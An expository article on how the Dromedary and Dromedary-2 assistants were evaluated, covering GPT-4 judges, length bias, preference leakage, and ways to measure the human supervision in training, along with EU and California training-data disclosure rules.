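### Dromedary's scores

The Vicuna team had GPT-4 write questions on topics such as role play, coding and rough numerical estimates, and collected answers from five chatbots. Sun and colleagues added Dromedary's answers and had GPT-4 rate them all for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The same proprietary model therefore wrote the questions and rated the answers. Dromedary was rated above Text-Davinci-003 and Alpaca but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did better than Vicuna on estimation, counterfactual, coding and math questions, and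 worse on knowledge, common sense, role play and writing, where a good answer needs more organization.

For this test, the researchers added two example conversations to Dromedary's prompt to improve its answers. One solves a programming problem, and the other, from the Vicuna project, compares renewable and non-renewable energy. Dromedary's stated count includes the five exemplars used to generate its training data but not these two. The researchers also ran the test without the examples and found similar strengths and weaknesses across topics.

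*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truthfulness with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "No comment" meets that standard, the test also measures whether an answer is informative.

Grading such answers by hand is slow, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to do it. They trained it on 6,900 reference answers they had written and about 15,500 model answers they had labeled true or false. On answers from models left out of its training, it agreed with their verdicts 90% to 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues used OpenAI models of this kind for both Dromedary papers. This judge is proprietary too, but its standard of truth comes from a documented set of human labels, while no one outside OpenAI can trace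 GPT-4's standard to such a set.

| Model | Truthful (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (base model) | 57 | 53 |
| Alpaca 65B | 47 | 47 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 60 | 59 |
| Vicuna 13B | 84 | 84 |
| Dromedary before the stage for longer answers | 74 | 57 |
| Dromedary | 72 | 61 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | – | 50 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | – | 64 |
| ChatGPT | 81 | 80 |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 89 | 75 |
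| Dromedary-2 | 98 | 84 |

Before Dromedary was trained to give longer answers, 17% of its answers were truthful but uninformative. Its principles require it to admit ignorance, and such answers count towards the truthfulness score even when they are unhelpful. On the stricter measure in the last column, the finished Dromedary scored 8 points higher than its base model. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, did much better with a base model one-fifth the size. Dromedary-2 only tied with Vicuna on this measure, although its truthfulness score of 98% was the highest. Its lead over LLaMA-2-Chat is less certain than it looks, because Sun and colleagues copied the two Llama 2 scores from Meta's report, and Meta's judge may have differed from theirs.

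Sun and colleagues found that the stage for longer answers improved GPT-4's ratings and raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, but lowered some multiple-choice scores, especially for ranking trustworthy answers first. They call this a "verbose tax". On HHH Eval, the overall score fell from 0.85 to 0.83, a difference of about 4 questions out of roughly 200, which could be chance. The larger concern is that developers who looked only at GPT-4's ratings would have seen the benefit of longer answers and missed any decline on other measures.

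### Dromedary-2 against LLaMA-2-Chat

The claim that a few exemplars and principles can replace more than a million human preferences depends on comparing Dromedary-2 with LLaMA-2-Chat. GPT-4 graded both assistants on MT-Bench, which uses single-answer grading, and on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions and reports how often GPT-4 chooses a model's answer over one from Text-Davinci-003.

| Test | Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
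|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, opening questions | 7.48 | 7.77 | 7.04 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up questions | 6.34 | 6.96 | 6.73 |
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.91 | 7.37 | 6.88 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | – | 88.32 | 92.66 |

Dromedary-2 scores higher than LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench but lower on AlpacaEval, where the gap amounts to about 35 instructions. Sun and colleagues report the MT-Bench result in the main text and the AlpacaEval result in an appendix, where they acknowledge that Dromedary-2 does slightly worse. Their abstract says that it significantly surpasses LLaMA-2-Chat on various benchmarks. From GPT-4's grades alone, it is safer to conclude that the two models are about equally good, which would still be impressive for a project that commissioned so few annotations.

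The two tests also rank other models differently. LLaMA-2-Chat beat ChatGPT on AlpacaEval, by 92.66% to 89.37%, but scored a full point lower on MT-Bench. GPT-4 judged both tests, so the questions and the grading method must account for the difference. A team that reports only one such test can get a favorable ranking even if its calculations are correct.

Sun and colleagues print several answers, which they call cherry-picked, to show what reinforcement learning changed. An explanation of quantum superposition more than doubled in length and gained an unrequested list of applications. When asked to talk like Elon Musk, the earlier version of the model said it could not fully imitate a real person, while the later one answered in character. The earlier version answered a problem about remainders with 8, which is impossible, and the later one gave the correct answer, 0. Reinforcement learning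 affected length, compliance and correctness, and a single grade from GPT-4 does not show how much each contributed to the higher score.

### Agreement between judges and people

The best defense of model judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

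GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were similar. Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat are fairly close by GPT-4's own grades, so the most important comparison in the SALMON paper is the kind where GPT-4 agrees with people least. Averaging over many questions would cancel most random errors but not a consistent bias.

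Studies from 2025 report similar or better agreement for newer judges on narrower tasks. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had models and human experts check whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each item in a list of criteria. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.589 between two experts. Between models and experts, it was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1, and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers chose o4-mini as their judge because it cost less.

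GPT-4o matched human labels on 92% of 1,200 items from *GuessArena* (2025), a test built around a guessing game, and the other judges matched them on more than 86%. These tasks specify what the judge should look for, which probably makes them easier than deciding which of two long answers is better. The results therefore support using model judges with detailed criteria more than using them to give a single overall grade.

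Cost is the other argument for model judges. Sun and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but say it is not always scalable or reproducible, and both papers leave human evaluation to future work. A team can run a model judge after every training run and grade each new model by the same standard, which would be hard with a changing group of people. This also makes model judges convenient for guiding development.

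### Length

GPT-4 gives higher grades to longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this by changing only the instructions to the model under test. It used a later version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the model that others are compared with. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 24.4% with the same change.

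Some of the preference for longer answers may reflect real quality, because a detailed answer can contain more useful information. GPT-4 was fairly good at detecting pure padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list to the answer. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 of the 23 cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred it in 21. Dubois and colleagues point out that people also favor longer answers, but developers can exploit a fixed automatic judge in ways they probably could not exploit people.

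Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits the equation

P(win) = σ(q + φ · tanh(d/s) + h).

Here q is the general difference in quality between the two models, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ is how strongly length affects the result. As in a reward model's loss, σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before. Setting d to 0 gives the corrected win rate. For example, if two models are equally good and φ is 1, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 68% of the time, and the correction brings this back to 50%.

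After correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on the requested length. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that their high scores had depended partly on length. LLaMA-2-Chat is such a model, so its lead over Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval may also be partly due to length.

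Length may have helped Dromedary-2 as well, since Sun and colleagues had rewarded longer answers during its training. The SALMON paper came out before the length correction and gives no corrected scores for either model. Applying the correction now might not settle the question, because according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), its estimate can be wrong when a model's answers vary too little in length, leaving no short answers to compare with the long ones. A model trained to write at length on nearly every topic could have this problem.

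### Related judges and preference leakage

A judge may also favor its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model about 25% higher. They considered their data too limited to call this a bias, partly because GPT-4 also favored some other models. Such self-preference could not help Dromedary directly, since GPT-4 did not write Dromedary's answers.

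A subtler problem arises when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had all three teachers judge the resulting students against one another. Their score measures how much higher a student's win rate is when its own teacher judges it. For a student of teacher i and a second judge j, they calculate

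(W(i, i) − M) / M, with M = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2,

where W(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to i's student. They then average the result with the corresponding figure for j's student. A score of 23.6%, for instance, could mean that each teacher gives its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other teacher's judgments put it at 38%.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
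|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the teachers and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge each other's students fairly, because the score compares two judges and cannot detect a preference they share.

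For the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias also depended on how the judge was related to the training data. It was 19% to 22% when the data came from a model that had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for more distant relatives. It was also small (5.2%) when the teachers supplied only preference labels, which suggests that using an AI to label preferences during training, as with Claude for talkie, is less of a problem than using one to write the answers. There was no sign of bias (−2.7%) when the students only had four of a teacher's answers in their prompts.

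Judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier identified the source of an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. By then Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5, so the researchers had to use Gemini 2.0 as the judge. In practice, this limits how repeatable evaluations with proprietary judges are, since a company can retire the model that produced a published result.

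Preference leakage probably worked against Dromedary. LLaMA wrote nearly all of Dromedary's training answers, while Vicuna learned from ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings may therefore have overstated Vicuna's lead. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) does, which is consistent with a bias toward Vicuna, though three models are weak evidence. The remaining concern is that the Dromedary models' exemplars partly follow the style of commercial chatbots. The result for answers in prompts is reassuring, but Li and colleagues did not test prompting with such exemplars and then fine-tuning on the answers they produced, as Sun and colleagues did.

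### Style and accuracy

High agreement between GPT-4 and people is less reassuring if both make the same mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were also initially surprised by how good the models seemed.

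Tests with known answers gave different results. LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell after training on the ChatGPT conversations, from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31%. LLaMA's scores on general knowledge and coding tests did not improve either. The models had mainly learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% after it. The share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

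In Gudibande and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. They conclude that people without expertise or much time can mistake confident, well-organized answers for correct ones, and that model judges may share this weakness. Zheng and colleagues found a related failure in grading math, where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even for some problems it could solve when asked directly. It failed in only 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

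Sun and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues' study for the style of Dromedary-2's sixth exemplar. Gudibande and colleagues describe nearly the same style in ChatGPT's answers when explaining how imitation models impress raters without being accurate. Some of Dromedary-2's high MT-Bench score could therefore come from its style. Tests that need no judge would show whether it also improved in substance.

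### Results without a proprietary judge

A program can check the answers to three of Dromedary-2's tests. Big-Bench Hard has difficult reasoning problems, HumanEval has programming tasks, and TydiQA has questions in many languages. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | Llama 2 70B (base model) | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard, direct answers | 53.1 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
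| Big-Bench Hard, with written reasoning | 57.7 | 52.2 | 66.3 |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 35.0 | 40.6 |
| TydiQA | 63.5 | 27.9 | 64.3 |

Dromedary-2 beat LLaMA-2-Chat on all four tests. It also improved on its base model by about 9 points in both coding and step-by-step written reasoning, so unlike the imitation models, it learned more than a style. But a good part of its lead exists because LLaMA-2-Chat scored below the base model on three of the four tests. On TydiQA, Dromedary-2 did little more than keep an ability that Meta's training had damaged in LLaMA-2-Chat. These tests measure what a model can do and provide little evidence of whether it is honest or declines dangerous requests.

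For the first Dromedary, the most informative result that doesn't depend on a proprietary judge is on HHH Eval. Dromedary scored 0.91 for harmlessness, compared with 0.71 for its base model, LLaMA. Sun and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the difference. On about 50 questions, that is a gain of some 10, which is too many to be likely by chance. Helpfulness and honesty improved by only 0.02 each, or about one question. These results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that Dromedary recognizes harm than to the claim that it is helpful.

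Dromedary also scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which Sun and colleagues report as higher than GPT-4 and a new record. The test involved no judge, but the comparison is still doubtful because some of Dromedary's lead may come from how it was tested. Sun and colleagues used what they call a modified method, in which they prompted Dromedary to mark each option as true or false and ranked the options by its replies. They took the other models' scores from OpenAI.

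None of these tests shows whether people would rather use Dromedary-2 or LLaMA-2-Chat. A direct comparison could be small. Gudibande and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 255 prompts, or 765 in total. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, so a comparison of that size would cost about $800 to $8,000. Experts who could check the answers for accuracy would probably charge more.

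## Ways to measure supervision

Researchers usually base claims about human data on a count of items, such as annotations, examples or lines. For Dromedary-2, the count is 6 if queries without answers are excluded and about 157,500 if they are included. Researchers can also measure supervision in hours, money or bits of information, or by removing an input and seeing how far performance falls. These measures suit different questions and can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

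### Items, hours and money

The number of items is easy to check, since anyone can open the Dromedary paper and count its 16 principles. A count is most useful when the items are alike, as with two sets of preference labels collected in the same way, and it misleads when they differ greatly in content. SIGMA's spec counts as one document although it has eight sections, and one exemplar can help a model as much as about 100 demonstrations. A developer could also lower the count by writing all 16 principles as one paragraph.

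Measuring supervision in dollars makes different kinds of work comparable, but the amount depends on who is paying. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human label, paying people for 160,000 new preference labels would cost at least $160,000 and perhaps more than $1.6 million. Generating them with a leading model would cost less than $1,600, and downloading Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is free, regardless of how much work went into it.

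Measuring supervision in hours would capture the work of writing principles and reading outputs, which costs little money but requires experience. However, developers seldom record that time, and an hour from someone who knows how chatbots fail may be worth many hours from someone who doesn't.

### An illustration in bits

In information theory, the information in text, labels and choices is measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. More generally, a message to which its reader assigned probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/16 carries 4 bits.

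As a rough illustration, Dromedary's principles and exemplars fill about 1,800 tokens, or about 5,400 bits at an assumed 3 bits per token.

A preference label can carry at most 1 bit, and less if it is noisy. After its first round of training, Dromedary-2's reward model predicted about 71% of the human choices in HH-RLHF. If the other 29% are noise, each label carries 1 − H(0.71) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). That is about 0.13 bits per label, or about 21,000 bits for 160,000 labels.

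When a developer tries k versions of a prompt and keeps the one a judge scores highest, the judge contributes at most log₂ k bits, because the result reveals only which version won. The table adds two such choices from experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Dubois and colleagues.

| Input | Items | Bits | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary's principles and exemplars | 21 | About 5,400 | Not tested separately |
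| HH-RLHF labels used for Dromedary-2 | 160,000 | About 21,000 | At most 0.46 points on MT-Bench |
| Best of 100 candidates for a fourth exemplar | 1 | At most 6.6 | 0.66 points on MT-Bench's opening questions |
| Asking for detailed instead of concise answers | 1 | 1 | 41 points in win rate on AlpacaEval |

The labels outnumber the principles and exemplars by about 7,600 to 1, but they carry only about four times as many bits. Both totals are uncertain. Many labels repeat information found in others, which lowers their total, but some of the reward model's errors may come from the model's own limitations rather than from noise in the labels, in which case the labels carry more. The principles would carry fewer bits for a model already trained on many similar rules.

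The effects come from different models and tests, so their sizes are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of growing with the number of bits. A single bit about length had a large effect, while 21,000 random coin flips would carry as much information as all the labels and teach a model nothing. Bits measure how much someone had to specify, not how valuable that information was or how hard it was to find. For example, choosing the fourth exemplar supplied 6.6 bits but took at least 8,000 graded answers.

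### How many bits a pretrained model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, used bits to measure how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. They define the complexity of task T at score δ, given a model θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

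The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of additional weights. The researchers compressed prompts and examples using the model's predictions, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers tried many and reported the shortest they found for each score, which is an upper limit on the true minimum.

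Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 90 words of plain text, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, a 3,992-bit program raised the English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. These programs are about as large as Dromedary's principles and exemplars in the illustration, which makes it more plausible that a few pages of text can greatly change a base model's behavior.

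Following instructions took more information. The models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. IFEval is closer to an assistant's work than arithmetic or translation is, but it doesn't test honesty or the handling of dangerous requests.

Post-training greatly reduced the number of bits needed. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Part of the reduction may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval. A low bit count, like a low annotation count, can therefore reflect earlier post-training.

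Program length also doesn't measure the search needed to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used task data to build and compare their programs, but counted only the length of the finished ones.

### Labels used to choose a prompt

An earlier debate about language models showed how much a method's results can depend on an uncounted search for good prompts or training settings. By 2021, several teams had reported that a model could learn a task from a few examples, but many had used much larger labeled sets for this search. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this "tuned few-shot learning". In true few-shot learning, the developer makes every choice using only the few examples provided.

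They tested the difference on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with up to 16 prompt wordings for each. Nine models received five labeled examples. To choose a wording without further labels, the researchers hid one of the five examples, checked how well the model predicted it from the other four, and repeated this for each example. They also tried a related method based on description length.

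The wordings chosen this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, which the researchers found using additional labeled examples. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest version of GPT-3, the first method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Picking one of 16 wordings conveys at most 4 bits of information, so a few bits from uncounted labels raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

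Perez and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should count the examples used for choosing together with those used for training. By the same rule, a developer who uses 8,000 grades to pick an exemplar should report both the grades and the exemplar.

Schick and Schütze, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET, a method that combines written instructions with fine-tuning on examples, performs well without a separate labeled set if correctly configured. This is a good reason not to extend the 2021 result to every method. But they credit PET's success to several design choices, and researchers usually learn which choices work by testing them on labeled data from other tasks. Perez and colleagues had already questioned earlier developers' claims to have used no such data.

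### Dependence

The prompt experiment measured dependence, the fall in performance when a method loses an input. If S is the score with every input and S₋ᵢ is the score without input i, the method's dependence on i is S − S₋ᵢ. Measuring dependence is the most direct way to find out whether a method needs an input, and it can show that one sentence matters more than thousands of labels. It does not show how much work the input took or who did that work.

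The result also depends on the test and on the other inputs. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, accounts for inputs that can substitute for each other. It averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model declines 90% of dangerous requests with a principle against them, an example refusal, or both, and 50% with neither. Each input then gets credit for 20 percentage points, although removing either one alone changes nothing. But the method requires a score for every combination of inputs, so seven inputs would need 128 training runs.

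Performance depends almost entirely on pretraining. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for an Olmo3-7B with random weights solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. This comparison does not show which parts of the pretraining text mattered. Finding out would require experiments like those of Tice and colleagues.

### Why self-improvement needs a pretrained model

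*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory of why models can improve without new labels. It describes self-improvement as a search for a set of answers that fit together. For answers a₁ to aₙ, coherence is

χ = Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer after learning from the previous ones. Coherence is never positive, and −χ is the number of bits it takes to describe the whole set of answers to the model. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description.

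The paper illustrates this with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Overall, 35% of people choose mustard for burgers, more than choose mayonnaise, and ketchup is also more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, at −1.74 bits compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup, because each choice makes the other likely.

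Debate between two copies of a model is an exact instance of this search. Internal Coherence Maximization, the procedure from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

Coherence favors true answers only if the model already assigns them higher probability. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to every combination of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations then takes 100 bits to describe, and coherence gives no reason to prefer the correct one. If pretraining has instead taught the model to assign each correct answer a 90% probability once it has seen the others, the correct combination takes only about 15 bits. In this illustration, pretraining supplied the other 85 bits.

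The main theorem covers a learner with some correct labels and many unlabeled questions. The learner chooses the set of answers with the highest score, which is its agreement with the labels minus a penalty that grows with its description length under a prior (a probability distribution over possible sets of answers). The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy, and this bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of that process.

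The theory assumes that the order in which a model learns its answers makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models. The theorem also concerns very unlikely bad outcomes, not typical ones. The paper acknowledges that raising a guaranteed minimum doesn't make a method the most accurate in practice, and it reports no comparison with other penalties. For learners that maximize coherence without a separate term for labels, as Internal Coherence Maximization does, the paper offers a conjecture and a heuristic argument. The theory therefore explains where the supervision comes from better than it predicts how well a given method will work.

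The guarantee no longer holds if the questions have nothing in common with the training data, because the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers can then grow without limit.

One of the paper's own experiments starts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Over 40 rounds in which the model revised its answers in light of one another, its accuracy on GSM8K problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Meta had reported 44.4% for the same model under different test conditions, so much of the gain may have recovered an ability the model already had from Meta's training.

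### A ladder of receding supervision

A classification can also describe human involvement without measuring its amount. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels by what people must keep providing while a model learns. The table's examples for L2 and L3 are inferences from the definitions of those levels.

| Level | What people provide during training | Example |
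|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer or judgment for each training item | Human preference labels in RLHF |
| L1 | Criteria that a reward model or judge applies to many items | The reward model in RLHF |
| L2 | Most tasks, while rewards come from sources such as the model's consistency or a program's results | Internal Coherence Maximization |
| L3 | Broad goals and limits, while the system generates or selects its own tasks | SIGMA's task generation |
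| L4 | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight | An idealized system |

The ladder helps assess whether training can continue after people can no longer keep up with it. A team at L0 needs more human work for every new task, while a team at L3 does not. But a single level can misdescribe a whole method. SIGMA, for example, generates its own tasks (L3) but grades the answers against a spec that people adapted (L1). Yang and colleagues therefore classify sources of supervision rather than entire pipelines.

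The paper labels some of the higher levels "Human-free Reward" and "Human-free Experience", but says these labels "do not imply the complete absence of human influence". People may still have written the reference answers, designed the environment or produced the pretraining text.

### What a supervision statement would contain

No single unit can measure all these inputs, so a complete supervision statement would list each one with a suitable measure. The last column of the table compares these fields with the European Union's template for summarizing training data.

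| Field | What the developer would report | Required by the EU template? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Name, version, data cutoff, and any instruction data or model-written text added in pretraining | Mostly |
| Queries and answers | Number of each, and who or what wrote them | In general terms, without numbers |
| Preference data | Number of comparisons, including public ones, and who or what judged them | In general terms, without numbers |
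| Principles, exemplars and other prompts | Full text and any sources | No |
| Other models | Name, version and task of every teacher, labeler and filter | Teachers and labelers, but not filters |
| Selection | Number of versions compared, and the labels or judge used to choose | No |
| Revisions | Changes made after reading outputs, and hours spent | No |
| Dependence | Change in score after removing each main input | No |
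| Evaluation | Judges of the final model, and their relation to its training data | No |

Such a statement can be short. Sun and colleagues already disclose most of what the first five fields would require for Dromedary-2, though they spread it across the main text and appendices.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train any general-purpose model they offer in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to alignment. Its section on synthetic data applies when a company trains a model directly on another model's outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback. The company must name any such model that is on the market and link to its summary if there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the company must give some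 information but has to describe their training data only in certain cases. In another section, the company must also describe labels it paid people to produce.

A summary that follows these rules would show that a developer had used GPT-4 to label preferences, but not how many labels there were. The template requires only the total amount of text, in one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so projects with 300 and 1.4 million annotations could report the same range.

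The section on synthetic data leaves out other inputs. Companies report public datasets elsewhere, and must name only those that make up more than 3% of their public data of the same type. HH-RLHF would fall far below that threshold for a company that also reports trillions of tokens of public pretraining text. The section also excludes the use of AI to clean data. Because it covers only data created by or for the company, it would miss chatbot answers that a web crawler collected by accident, like those DeepSeek disclosed. These limits exist partly because the template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their legal rights.

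The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025, but compliance was slow at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in January 2026, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Three of the five documents received full marks for transparency about synthetic and other data, while Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 scored 60% and the Phi-4 document scored 9%.

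Companies have had a stronger reason to comply since August 2, 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On August 24, the office sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

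California has required similar disclosures, including about synthetic data, since January 2026. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) considers the early disclosures vague and objects that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer chose them. Orr argues that developers build datasets by trial and error, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly. If developers recorded rejected versions and revisions as they worked, outsiders could see some of the judgments that a list of the final data leaves out.
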